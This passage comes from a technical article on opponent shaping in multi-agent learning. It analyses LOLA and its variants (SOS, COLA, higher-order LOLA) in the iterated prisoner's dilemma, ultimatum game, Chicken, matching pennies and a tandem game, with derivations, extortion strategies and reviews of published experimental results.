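In the two-round game agent 1 would like agent 2 to cooperate at the lowest possible price. Once b has reached zero, both slopes vanish at

$$a=\frac{1}{2\gamma}\approx0.52,\qquad q=3\eta .$$

This is a possible rest point if η is below 1/3, so that q is below 1. At this point, agent 2 gives up 1 point to cooperate and expects exactly 1 point back, so it is indifferent and earns the same as under mutual defection. Each time agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 receives 2 points and gives up half a point on average in return, so it keeps the entire gain of 1.5 points.

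Whether the agents settle there depends on their step sizes. Both slopes are linear in a and q, so each simultaneous update multiplies the pair's displacement from the rest point by a fixed matrix. If δ₂ is agent 2's actual step size, the matrix for original LOLA is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-2\eta\gamma^2\delta & -\gamma\delta\\ 2\gamma\delta_2 & 1\end{pmatrix},
\qquad \det = 1-2\gamma^2\delta\,(\eta-\delta_2).$$

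For ordinary step sizes, the pair spirals around the rest point because agent 2 responds to a while agent 1 responds to q. The spiral shrinks if the determinant is below 1, which requires η > δ₂. If agent 1 assumes the right step size (η = δ₂), the two circle the rest point without approaching it. If it assumes too small a step (η < δ₂), they spiral outward until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

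The middle term doesn't move the rest point, because agent 2's learning step is zero there, but it doubles the damping. The top-left entry becomes 1 − 4ηγ²δ, and the spiral shrinks whenever 2η > δ₂. LOLA with both terms therefore settles when its assumed step size is correct. In the run tabulated above, where η was three times agent 2's step size, a climbs to 0.88 and q reaches 1 after 15 updates. Agent 1 then lowers a, and the pair eventually settles at a ≈ 0.52 and q = 0.9.

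With larger η, original LOLA becomes more generous. Between η = 1/3 and about 0.48, it comes to rest with q = 1 and a somewhere between 0.52 and 1, and above that range it returns every act of cooperation. This generosity comes from an error. The formula still predicts that raising a further would make agent 2 cooperate more, even though agent 2 already cooperates every time. Sigmoid parameters remove the error because their derivative shrinks to zero as q approaches 1. With b at zero, the agents can then come to rest only at a ≈ 0.52, however large η is.

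A LOLA learner facing a naive one therefore has no stable incentive to split the gain fairly. In this small game, it moves toward giving the opponent the smallest reward that still gets it to cooperate.

### Influence that isn't cooperative

The shaping term pushes agent 1 to influence agent 2's learning in any way that benefits agent 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 does this by rewarding agent 2's cooperation, but other games allow other kinds of influence.

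Hutter gives an example from the ultimatum game. A proposer divides $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair split but can reject an unfair one, and then both get nothing. Let f be the probability of a fair offer and c the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one:

$$V_{\text{proposer}}=5f+8(1-f)c,\qquad V_{\text{responder}}=5f+2(1-f)c .$$

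A naive responder always raises c, since $2 is better than nothing, and its slope in c is 2(1 − f). A LOLA responder also takes into account that the proposer's slope in f is 5 − 8c, which rises as c falls. This adds a shaping term of −8η(5 − 2c). At f = c = 1/2, the naive slope is 1 and the shaping term is −32η, so the responder starts to lower c, rejecting more unfair offers, once η exceeds 1/32. In Hutter's calculation, with sigmoid parameters and η = 1, the responder's gradient was negative in part of the parameter space. The responder influences the proposer by threatening to reject unfair offers, and both players lose money when it does reject one.

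Chicken also rewards threats. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a LOLA learner facing most random policies drives straight with high probability after one update, to make the other driver swerve.

Influence can also benefit both sides. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applied one shaping algorithm to several games, with a small language model in each role. In the IPD, matching pennies and Chicken, the shaper steered its naive opponent toward outcomes it could exploit. In Stag Hunt, where players get the best payoff only by hunting together, and in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper improved the joint result. Like LOLA, the algorithm trains the shaper only on its own return, although it does not differentiate through the opponent's learning step.

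Agent 2's return enters the shaping term only through its cross-derivative, which agent 1 uses to predict how agent 2 will learn. If someone fined agent 2 ten points in every round, agent 2's return would fall but agent 1's update would stay the same. OpenAI's description of LOLA agents as acting from "a self-interest that incorporates the goals of others" is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Letcher and colleagues more accurately write that a LOLA agent aligns the opponent's learning step with its own interest and exploits the opponent's dynamics.

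### From reciprocity to extortion

The same kind of policy can share the gains from cooperation equally or take nearly all of them. To see this, let the game repeat indefinitely without discounting. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 cooperates and never after it defects. If agent 2 cooperates in a long-run share x₂ of rounds, agent 1 cooperates in a share ax₂, whatever strategy agent 2 uses. Compared with mutual defection, the average gains per round are

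$$\text{agent 1: }(2-a)\,x_2,\qquad \text{agent 2: }(2a-1)\,x_2 .$$

With a = 1, the policy is tit-for-tat apart from its opening move, and both agents gain the same amount. With a = 0.75, agent 1 gains two and a half times as much as agent 2. Agent 2 still does best by always cooperating, because a is above Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of 1/2. At exactly 1/2, agent 2 gains nothing and is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

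As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts, Press and Dyson also proved that some memory-one strategies enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* distinguishes extortionate strategies, which earn more than the opponent by a fixed ratio, from equalizers, which fix the opponent's payoff. The policies with a between 1/2 and 1 are extortionate, and the ratio applies to the players' gains over mutual defection. At a = 1/2 the policy is an equalizer, and the rest point of the two-round game is the discounted counterpart of that equalizer.

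An extorted learner can still be better off than it would have been without a shaper. With a = 0.75, agent 2 gets the smaller share, but if it always cooperates, it earns half a point more per round than it would under mutual defection. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a game where agents pick apples and clean a polluted river. The shaping agents left much of the cleaning to naive partners, yet those partners earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods tested.

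A shaper that optimises over many of its opponent's updates can leave the opponent worse off. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats each complete repeated game as one move in a longer game, during which the opponent learns, and optimises its total return over 100 of the opponent's updates. Against a naive learner in the IPD, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per step, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation, while the naive learner got −2.14, worse than mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperated, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner lost so much because its gradient steps were too small for it to adapt quickly enough when M-FOS switched policies. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with an opponent that computed a nearly perfect response to each new policy, M-FOS settled on approximately Press and Dyson's extortion strategy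 and averaged −0.71.

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it doesn't plan a long period of generosity followed by a betrayal. Against a naive opponent in the IPD, it earns the larger share, but both agents do better than they would if both defected. Foerster and colleagues call LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner".

### Why two extortioners end up cooperating

Pairs of LOLA learners arrive at tit-for-tat, even if LOLA leans toward extortion, because each agent's attempt to extort gives the other a reason to cooperate.

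Suppose both agents use the policy with a = 0.75 and b = 0. Every defection provokes another, and in the long run they both defect. But each faces an opponent whose reciprocity is above 1/2, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's condition each gains from cooperating more. If agent 1 forgives defection with a small probability ε, it cooperates in about 2.3ε of all rounds, because agent 2 often returns its cooperation and agent 1 often reciprocates in turn. Each unit of cooperation earns agent 1 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, for a gain of about 1.14ε. Ordinary self-interest now leads both agents away from mutual defection, and they become more generous than they would be toward a naive learner.

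Meulemans and colleagues tested this account with exact gradients on the IPD. They trained agents against naive learners until the agents learned to extort, then trained two of them against each other, and their policies became cooperative. In their account, both pressures matter because naive opponents reward extortion, which moves an agent away from constant defection, and opponents that already extort reward cooperation.

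They argue that LOLA combines the two pressures in a single update. The naive learner that LOLA simulates starts from the real opponent's current parameters. After one small step it still closely resembles the real opponent, so agent 1's gradient includes the incentive to cooperate with an extortioner. If agent 1 simulates many steps, the simulated opponent drifts from the real one and this incentive disappears.

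Their experiments fit this explanation. Over 64 runs, pairs of LOLA learners cooperated with a few look-ahead steps but earned low returns with many. To test whether the low returns came from plain defection, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner learned to cooperate on unequal terms, so the frozen policy was extortionate. Adding the ordinary gradient at the real opponent's current parameters also improved returns for pairs with many look-ahead steps, as the explanation predicts.

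Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same sequence without differentiating through a learning step. They first trained an agent against random memory-one policies, and it learned to work out its opponent's policy during a game and adapt to it. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When they trained two copies of the extortioner against each other, both moved toward cooperation, within individual games and over the course of training. The mechanism therefore requires an opponent that adapts and a learner whose update reflects the benefits of influencing that adaptation, but it doesn't require LOLA's particular gradient.

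## What do LOLA learners do when gradients are exact?

Because the repeated games above have a closed-form return, researchers can run LOLA on them without sampling noise. If the agents then fail to cooperate, the cause is the learning rule or its settings, not a poor estimate of the gradient.

### Pairs of LOLA learners

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents with memory-one policies in 50 independent runs. Both agents in a pair used the same rule, either naive learning or original LOLA. The games were the IPD with γ = 0.96 and iterated matching pennies with γ = 0.9, a value they chose because it made learning more stable. Rewards are averages per step at the end of training, with standard deviations across runs in brackets:

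| Pair | IPD: tit-for-tat | IPD: reward | Matching pennies: Nash | Matching pennies: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |

In the IPD, LOLA pairs earned close to −1, the payoff for full cooperation, and naive pairs close to −2, the payoff for full defection. The 20.8% looks odd because the paper describes the naive agents as defecting in every situation.

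The 20.8% figure can't be a share of the 50 runs, because 20.8% of 50 is 10.4. Also, if a fifth of the naive pairs had played tit-for-tat while the rest defected, the average reward would have been about −1.79, which doesn't match the reported average. The caption describes the figure as the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat but gives no method for measuring it.

Counting by situation fits the numbers better, and would explain how agents that nearly always defect can score 20%. Fifty runs with five situations each make 250 cases. Two tit-for-tat players both cooperate at the start and after CC, both defect after DD, and make opposite moves after CD and DC. A pair that always defects matches this pattern only after DD, so it scores 20%. Forty-nine such pairs and one cooperating pair with three matches would produce 52 matches out of 250, which is the naive learners' figure. Forty-nine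 pairs at −2 and one at −1 also give the table's average of −1.98 and standard deviation of 0.14. This is a reconstruction, and LOLA's 81.0% doesn't fit it perfectly, since it would be 202.5 cases.

An average reward of −1.06 allows at most three fully defecting pairs out of 50. On this reading, most of the remaining 19% would then come from pairs that cooperate but wouldn't respond as tit-for-tat players in situations they rarely reach, so 81% isn't LOLA's success rate either.

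The reward alone doesn't show whether the agents learned to reciprocate, because two unconditional cooperators also earn −1 each. The final policies, which Foerster and colleagues plotted for all 50 runs, are the evidence for reciprocity. Most LOLA agents cooperated at the start and after the opponent had cooperated, and defected after it had defected.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with an explicit test. A pair "finds tit-for-tat" if it earns more than 80% of the best joint reward and each agent cooperates with probability below 0.65 after the opponent defects. The second condition excludes unconditional cooperators. They used a related game with an adjustable benefit of cooperation and did 20 runs for each value. After they tuned LOLA's settings, it passed in every run whenever the game was a real dilemma, and naive learners never passed.

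They call their thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and 0.65 is lenient. An agent that always cooperates after cooperation and 64% of the time after defection has a reciprocity of only 0.36. In one version of their game, the cost of cooperating is half its benefit, as with the LOLA payoffs, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's condition an opponent would gain from cooperating only if the agent's reciprocity were above 0.5.

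The most recent replication, from November 2026, is in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Lee, Wang and colleagues reran the original IPD experiment to check their implementation. Their LOLA pairs averaged −1.04 and naive pairs −1.98.

### Matching pennies

The average reward in matching pennies is zero whatever the agents do, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Naive agents ended with nearly deterministic policies that an opponent could easily exploit, so their rewards varied widely between runs. LOLA agents' rewards varied less because they settled at the only Nash equilibrium, playing heads half the time.

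The single-round game shows why. With the returns used earlier, V¹ = xy and V² = −xy, the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. A simultaneous naive step takes (x, y) to (x + δy, y − δx), which multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + δ². Letcher and colleagues use this example to show that naive learners move outward at any step size. Original LOLA subtracts ηx from agent 1's slope and ηy from agent 2's, which changes the factor to

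$$(1-\delta\eta)^2+\delta^2 .$$

With δ = η = 0.5, the factor is 0.81, compared with 1.25 for naive learners, so the LOLA pair spirals inward. Each agent still tries to exploit the other's deviation from 50/50, but it limits its own deviation because a larger one would give the opponent more to exploit at the next step.

Because original LOLA and LookAhead are the same rule in zero-sum games, evidence for shaping has to come from the IPD.

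### Removing the shaping term

Letcher and colleagues ran that comparison by training pairs of agents in the IPD 300 times, with γ = 0.96 and a rate of 1 for both the agents' own steps and the lookahead. The agents started with random policies centred on a cooperation probability of 1/2. Their version of LOLA includes the middle term, so LookAhead differs from it only in lacking the shaping term.

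LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged close to −1 per step. LookAhead pairs and naive learners mostly defected. Stable opponent shaping, a variant that weakens the shaping term when it threatens convergence, performed almost identically to LOLA.

The experiment also included consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment, which use second derivatives to stabilise learning. Pairs of agents using either method mostly defected too. Second derivatives therefore aren't enough to produce cooperation, because they have to measure how an agent can influence the opponent's next learning step.

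More elaborate anticipation doesn't replace shaping either. In competitive gradient descent, the two agents' updates form a Nash equilibrium of a simplified local version of the game. Willi and colleagues proved that expanding this method as a series gives increasing orders of LookAhead, in which each agent anticipates a co-player's step that already anticipates its own. In their IPD experiments with a look-ahead rate of 1, competitive gradient descent ended in mutual defection, while LOLA learned tit-for-tat with or without the Taylor approximation.

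### The look-ahead rate

When Willi and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.03, every method they tested defected, including LOLA.

The hand calculation for two coin-tossing agents gives a likely reason. In that calculation, cooperation was rewarded only when η exceeded about 0.022. Willi and colleagues used sigmoid parameters, which raise this threshold 16-fold, as in the two-round game, to about 0.34. Including the middle term lowers it to about 0.28. At a rate of 0.03, the agent's first steps therefore lower all its cooperation probabilities, as a naive learner's would, while a rate of 1 is well above the threshold.

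The successful experiments use large rates. Letcher and colleagues used 1, and so did Lee and colleagues in a later tournament.

Willi and colleagues used the same value for the look-ahead rate and the agents' actual step size, so their experiments don't show whether agents that learn slowly would cooperate if they assumed a large step for the opponent. Hutter's experiments, described earlier, varied only the look-ahead rate, and low rates still led to defection.

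A high rate causes problems for some of the more elaborate rules. At a rate of 1, higher-order LOLA, in which each agent assumes that the other is also a LOLA learner, diverged and earned low returns. COLA, a method that trains the two agents' update rules to be consistent with each other, learned a noisier version of tit-for-tat and came close to the best joint reward.

### Against other learning algorithms

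Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA with exact gradients in a round-robin tournament. Every pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. The other entrants were older algorithms, with settings taken from a 2002 paper:

- a naive Q-learner, which estimates the value of each of its own actions
- a joint-action Q-learner, which estimates values for combinations of both players' actions
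- policy hill-climbing, which gradually shifts a mixed policy toward the action with the highest estimated value
- "Win or Learn Fast", which learns faster when it is losing

LOLA had the highest average return in the IPD and finished near the middle in matching pennies. None of its opponents learns by the exact gradient step that LOLA assumes, so the IPD result suggests that LOLA's forecast can be useful even when its details are wrong. However, the ranking depends on the entrants, and no other entrant was designed to shape its opponents.

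Lee and colleagues held a tournament with stronger opponents. Each pair played 128 series of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match, and the learners updated between matches. The payoffs were standard, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation. Their LOLA agent had no access to the opponent's parameters, so it fitted a model to the opponent's observed moves and computed exact derivatives from that model.

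LOLA came second of nine in the IPD with an average of 1.96 points per round. The winner, with 2.18, was the method the paper proposes, which learns an update rule by training against a population of opponents. The naive learner came eighth with 1.64. In matching pennies, LOLA came sixth of seven and lost 0.08 points per round on average. An agent that always plays 50/50 would average zero against anyone, so LOLA must have spent part of the time away from that equilibrium, even though it settles there against a copy of itself.

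### Should both agents adopt LOLA?

Foerster and colleagues asked whether a self-interested agent would choose LOLA over other gradient rules. They paired naive learners and LOLA learners with each other and with second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA learner. The average rewards per step in the IPD, with agent 1's listed first, were:

| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2 is naive | Agent 2 uses LOLA | Agent 2 uses second-order LOLA |
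|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" concludes that LOLA dominates naive learning, meaning that an agent does better with LOLA whichever of the two rules its opponent uses. The table supports this. Against a naive opponent, switching from naive learning to LOLA raises agent 1's reward from −1.99 to −1.28, and the opponent gains too, though less. Against a LOLA opponent, the same switch raises agent 1's reward from −1.54 to −1.04. The paper instead compares −1.04 with −1.28, which shows only that a LOLA learner earns more against another LOLA learner than against a naive one.

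An agent that switches from LOLA to second-order LOLA against a LOLA opponent gets −1.17 instead of −1.04, and its opponent also does slightly worse. So if both agents use LOLA, neither gains by changing alone to either of the other rules. The table doesn't show what two second-order learners get against each other, so we can't conclude from it that LOLA is the best choice against all three rules.

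The poor result for second-order LOLA may also be weak evidence about whether LOLA can be exploited. These experiments used a step size of 0.5, and Willi and colleagues found that higher-order corrections become unreliable at large step sizes. An agent that models its opponent correctly could still lose because its own update is unstable.

Foerster and colleagues present the result as preliminary and note that an adversary could search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA instead of following a local gradient. Lu and colleagues later did this with M-FOS, which learned to exploit both LOLA and naive learners. The case for adopting LOLA therefore covers only the few gradient rules in the table.

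Even the comparison with naive learning depends on the setting. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, LOLA earned 2.90 points per round against the naive learner, which earned 2.60. As in the original table, both did well and LOLA earned more. But no entrant earned more against LOLA than the naive learner did, and LOLA did much worse against itself. On a scale where 0 is the worst entrant's result against its own copy and 1 is the best entrant's, LOLA scored 0.43, or roughly 1.8 points per round if the worst pairs mostly defected.

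An agent facing LOLA in that tournament would therefore have done better to stay naive. LOLA was still the better choice against a naive opponent, so each agent would have preferred to be the only one using it. The same researchers' LOLA pairs cooperated almost fully under the original conditions, so a faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the result. The tournament differed from those conditions in its payoffs, its limited number of updates and its use of a fitted opponent model, and the results don't separate the effects of these differences.

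## When does the lookahead gradient lead learners astray?

LOLA can leave both agents worse off than naive learning even when it computes every derivative exactly. Letcher and colleagues built the tandem game to demonstrate this. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push their pedals with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. They move coherently only if the forces roughly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their returns are

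$$V^1=2x-(x+y)^2,\qquad V^2=2y-(x+y)^2 .$$

### Both riders push too hard

Let s = x + y be the total force. Each rider's own slope is 2 − 2s, so naive learners stop on the line s = 1, where their returns sum to zero. Both returns have a cross-derivative of −2, and rider 1's return has slope −2s in rider 2's force. The LOLA gradient with both correction terms is therefore

$$\underbrace{2(1-s)}_{\text{own gradient}}\;\underbrace{-\,4\eta(1-s)}_{\text{middle term}}\;+\;\underbrace{4\eta s}_{\text{shaping term}} .$$

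On the line s = 1 the first two terms vanish, but the shaping term equals 4η. Rider 1 calculates that pushing one unit harder will reduce rider 2's next step by 2η, which would benefit rider 1. Rider 2 makes the same calculation, so both push harder and neither eases off. The gradient reaches zero only at

$$s=\frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

For η below 1/4, the resting point is greater than 1. At η = 0.1 it is 4/3, and the average return is −4/9 instead of 0. Both riders always have the same gradient, so the difference between their forces never changes, and each ends up exactly 4/9 worse off than if the same pair had learned naively. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times at this rate and got the predicted average. Above η = 1/4, the resting point no longer exceeds 1, contrary to their statement that it does so at every positive rate, and LOLA learners move ever further away from it.

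Original LOLA, which omits the middle term, also overshoots, but only to s = 1/(1 − 2η) = 1.25, so the middle term makes the problem worse here. Beyond the line, each rider expects the other to ease off and therefore pushes harder.

The same behaviour benefits a LOLA agent when its opponent is naive. If only rider 1 uses LOLA, with η and both step sizes at 0.1, the total force settles at 1.125. Rider 1 then pushes 0.025 harder at every update, and rider 2 reduces its force by the same amount. Rider 1's return grows without limit while rider 2's falls. Letcher and colleagues call LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects the other to yield, and both lose when both behave this way.

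### Which resting points are worth keeping?

The points on the line s = 1 are fixed points, where every agent's own gradient is zero. A naive learner that reaches one stays there, but a LOLA learner may leave because its shaping term depends on how the opponent's parameters affect the LOLA learner's return, and that effect need not be zero.

Fixed points include some that learners should leave. Suppose both agents have the return −xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by moving alone, but both gain without limit if x rises while y falls. Letcher and colleagues therefore aim for stable fixed points. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of all the agents' own gradients with respect to all the parameters. A fixed point is stable if

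$$v^TJv\le 0\quad\text{for every small displacement } v,$$

so that the gradients never push the agents further in the direction in which they have strayed. The origin fails this test in the game above. Every point on the tandem line passes it, because there $v^TJv=-2(v_1+v_2)^2$.

Even a stable fixed point isn't always the best outcome. Letcher gives an example with returns V¹ = y − xy and V² = xy − x. The recommended point under naive theory is the origin, where both agents get 0. Setting the LOLA gradient to zero at η = 0.1 gives x ≈ −0.08 and y ≈ 0.12, where the returns are about 0.12 and 0.07. The thesis prints a different value for y, but its conclusion that both agents gain is correct. LOLA improves on the fixed point here because it accounts for terms that an agent cannot change directly but its opponent can.

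The tandem line isn't the best joint outcome either. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, point out that a total force of 1/2 would give each rider 0.25. Their method adds a multiple of the other agent's return to each agent's objective and learns the multiple during play. Pairs of agents using it learned a multiple of about 1 and received roughly 0.25 each. However, the method changes the agents' objectives, and a LOLA opponent exploited the weight they placed on its return.

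Qiao and colleagues also tested LOLA on a Stag Hunt in which hunting the stag together gives each player a reward of 4 and hunting hares gives 1. LOLA pairs averaged only 0.90. Bringing learners back to stable fixed points would not help, because both outcomes are equilibria.

### Stable opponent shaping

Letcher and colleagues propose stable opponent shaping (SOS) to fix the failure in the tandem game. SOS uses the partial stop-gradient, keeping the LookAhead gradient at full strength and multiplying the shaping term by a factor p that it recalculates at every update. LookAhead preserves fixed points because both of its terms are zero there.

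Stack both agents' LookAhead gradients into one vector g, their shaping terms (including the factor η) into S, and their own gradients into ξ. Both agents move along g + pS, where p is the smaller of

$$p_1=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g\cdot S\ge 0\\[2pt] \min\!\Big\{1,\;\dfrac{\kappa\lVert g\rVert^2}{|g\cdot S|}\Big\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad
p_2=\begin{cases}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 & \text{if } \lVert\xi\rVert<\tau\\[2pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

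The constants κ and τ lie between 0 and 1. The criterion for p₁ keeps shaping at full strength unless it opposes LookAhead, in which case shaping may cancel at most a fraction κ of the movement along g. The agents therefore can't come to rest where LookAhead would still move them. The criterion for p₂ fades shaping out as the agents' own gradients approach zero, which lets them settle at a fixed point.

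At LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, s = 4/3, the LookAhead slope of −0.53 and the shaping term of +0.53 cancel. With κ = 0.5, SOS halves the shaping term, leaving a slope of −0.27 that moves the riders back toward the line. Close to the line, p₂ equals 8(1 − s)², so the shaping term shrinks with the square of the distance to the line. LookAhead dominates there because its slope shrinks only in proportion to that distance. In the experiments, SOS always reached the line, with an average return of 0.

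Letcher and colleagues prove three results for SOS with sufficiently small learning rates. SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one. If it converges at all, it converges to a fixed point. If it starts at a random point near a strict saddle, which is a fixed point with at least one direction of escape, it almost surely doesn't converge to that saddle. LookAhead also converges locally and avoids strict saddles.

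These guarantees are local and don't ensure that learners reach a good equilibrium. In the IPD, the researchers chose a small τ of 0.1 so that shaping would not fade out near a poor fixed point. The convergence proofs also require J to be invertible at the fixed point, which fails in the tandem game because moving along the line changes neither rider's gradient. The evidence for SOS in that game therefore comes from the direct calculation and the experiment.

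Letcher and colleagues found that SOS matched LOLA in the IPD. They also tested SOS on a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates data and another tries to tell it from real data. Naive learning failed to reproduce a distribution with several clusters, while SOS covered all of them. LOLA also did well, so its failure to preserve fixed points doesn't harm it in every game.

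### Large steps defeat the repair

The guarantees for SOS do not cover large rates. Willi and colleagues prove that both LOLA and SOS diverge in single-round matching pennies at any rate above 1. At a rate of 2, pure LookAhead multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 13 at each update. Any shaping increases that factor, so no choice of p can return the agents to equilibrium.

SOS learners crashed in Chicken at high rates, as did learners using the Taylor version of LOLA. In this version of the game, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, each loses 100.

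A hand calculation suggests why the Taylor version crashed and the direct version swerved. Suppose each driver's probability of driving straight is a sigmoid of one parameter and starts at 50%, and the look-ahead rate and step size are both 0.5. Driver 1's naive slope is −12.25, which favors swerving. The Taylor version predicts that the other driver will swerve and extrapolates the benefit linearly, which changes the slope to +66. One update then adds 33 to each driver's parameter. Both now drive straight almost every time, and the sigmoid is so flat there that later gradients barely change the parameters.

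The direct version evaluates the return after the other driver's predicted learning step. By then, that driver's predicted chance of driving straight is only 0.2%, so driver 1 gains little by pushing it further toward swerving, and the slope is only +0.54. SOS does not prevent the crash at this starting point because the LookAhead gradient, which uses the same linear prediction, also points toward driving straight. The shaping term points the same way, so SOS keeps it at full strength.

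### Modelling the opponent as a LOLA learner

SOS weakens shaping when it conflicts with LookAhead, but it leaves LOLA's model of the opponent unchanged. Two LOLA agents each predict a naive step that the other won't take. Higher-order LOLA tries to correct this. Let $h_i^{n}$ be agent i's update at order n, with order 0 being naive learning. The next order is

$$h_1^{n+1}=\eta\,\nabla_1\big[V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+h_2^{n})\big],\qquad
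h_2^{n+1}=\eta\,\nabla_2\big[V^2(\theta^1+h_1^{n},\theta^2)\big].$$

Order 1 is ordinary LOLA with direct differentiation. If the updates converge as the order n grows, the one-level mismatch between two identical agents disappears in the limit. Willi and colleagues prove that if the derivatives of the updates also converge, the limiting updates are consistent, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the update the other makes.

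The orders don't always converge. In the tandem game at η = 1, the steps at successive orders are 2 − 2s, 6 − 2s, 14 − 2s and so on. At s = 0, a naive rider would raise its force by 2, a LOLA rider by 6 and a second-order rider by 14. At each higher order, a rider expects a larger push from the other rider and pushes harder in response.

We can find the threshold by hand. Each order's update in this game is a linear function of s. If its slope is B and u = 1 + B, the next order has u′ = 1 − 2ηu². Repeating this rule converges only for η below 3/8. Experiments by Willi and colleagues fit this threshold, since higher orders predicted each other more accurately than lower ones at a rate of 0.3 but showed no steady improvement at 0.5. They found similar thresholds at different rates in other games.

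### COLA and the consistency equations

COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, avoids the sequence of orders and looks directly for two updates f₁ and f₂ that predict each other:

$$f_1=\eta\,\nabla_1\big[V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f_2)\big],\qquad
f_2=\eta\,\nabla_2\big[V^2(\theta^1+f_1,\theta^2)\big].$$

Each agent's update is a function of both agents' current parameters, and the equations must hold for every setting of those parameters. Willi and colleagues represent each function with a small neural network. They sample many pairs of policies, measure the difference between the two sides of each equation, and train the networks to reduce it. After training, they use the networks to update agents in a game. The method needs no derivatives above second order, whereas each extra level of higher-order LOLA requires another round of differentiation.

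In the tandem game at a rate of 1, LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA all diverged, while COLA converged. The squared error in the consistency equations was 128 for LOLA, 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA and practically zero for COLA. In matching pennies, a proof supports COLA's advantage by showing that the consistent linear update approaches equilibrium at any positive rate. At a rate of 2, each step of this update reduces the squared distance to equilibrium to 5/81 of its previous value.

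COLA was also the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split in the ultimatum game at a high look-ahead rate. At low rates, every method ended with the unfair split.

The IPD results are weaker evidence for consistency itself, because COLA's networks did not solve the equations accurately in that game. At a rate of 1, their error was about 1.06, far below that of the diverging higher orders of LOLA but well above zero. At a rate of 0.03, COLA's error was 0.16, compared with about 0.002 for ordinary LOLA.

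### Consistency doesn't remove the overshoot

Letcher attributed LOLA's overshooting to the false assumptions that the opponent is naive and that it responds immediately. Later work considered the assumption of a naive opponent as a possible explanation for LOLA's failure to preserve fixed points. It can't be the whole explanation, because consistent agents, which correctly anticipate each other's updates, also fail to stop on the line of fixed points in the tandem game.

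They don't. Suppose both riders use the same linear update h(s) with slope B. The consistency equation becomes

$$h=2\eta\,\big[1-(s+h)(1+B)\big].$$

At a resting point h = 0, so 1 + B = 1/s. Matching the coefficients of s on the two sides gives B = −2η(1 + B)². Substituting 1/s for 1 + B then gives

$$s^2-s=2\eta .$$

The left-hand side is the average loss, so the riders' average return is −2η, below the 0 they would get on the line. These are the results for η = 0.1, using direct differentiation throughout:

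| Rule | Total force at rest | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1.00 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.31 | −0.41 |
| Second-order LOLA | 1.12 | −0.14 |
| Third-order LOLA | 1.19 | −0.23 |
| Limit of higher orders (consistent) | 1.17 | −0.20 |

Modelling the opponent correctly halves LOLA's loss here but doesn't eliminate it. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that no linear consistent pair of updates in this game preserves more than one stable fixed point, whatever the rate. They also give a pair that preserves none at a rate of 1. The equations can have several solutions, although COLA's training runs tended to find similar ones.

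This refutes the explanation based on inconsistency, but the assumption of an immediate response remains, because f₂ in the consistency equations still depends on the parameters that agent 1 is choosing. LookAhead drops that dependence and preserves the fixed points, but it can no longer shape the other agent's learning. Willi and colleagues describe the arrogant behaviour as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

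*Meta-Value Learning* (2023) proposes a different consistent objective, which evaluates the game after all players have followed its gradient, so the imagined learning process matches the real one. SOS and COLA are closer to the original rule, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* notes that both share LOLA's core limitations, including its short horizon and its need to know the opponent's learning rule.

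### The same policy, different parameters

LOLA's result also depends on how the agents describe their policies. Suppose an agent replaces its parameters θ with new ones φ, where θ = Qφ and Q is an invertible matrix. It can still represent exactly the same policies. By the chain rule, its gradient in the new parameters is $Q^T\nabla_\theta V$, so a step of size δ along it changes the original parameters by

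$$\delta\,QQ^T\,\nabla_\theta V .$$

The policy can move in a different direction unless QQᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. In LOLA, this applies to both the agent's own step and the forecast of the opponent's step.

Zhao and colleagues tested such a change on the memory-one IPD. One of the new parameters raises cooperation after the agent cooperated and the opponent defected, but lowers it twice as strongly in the other four situations. (The sigmoid's inputs, called log-odds, measure these changes.)

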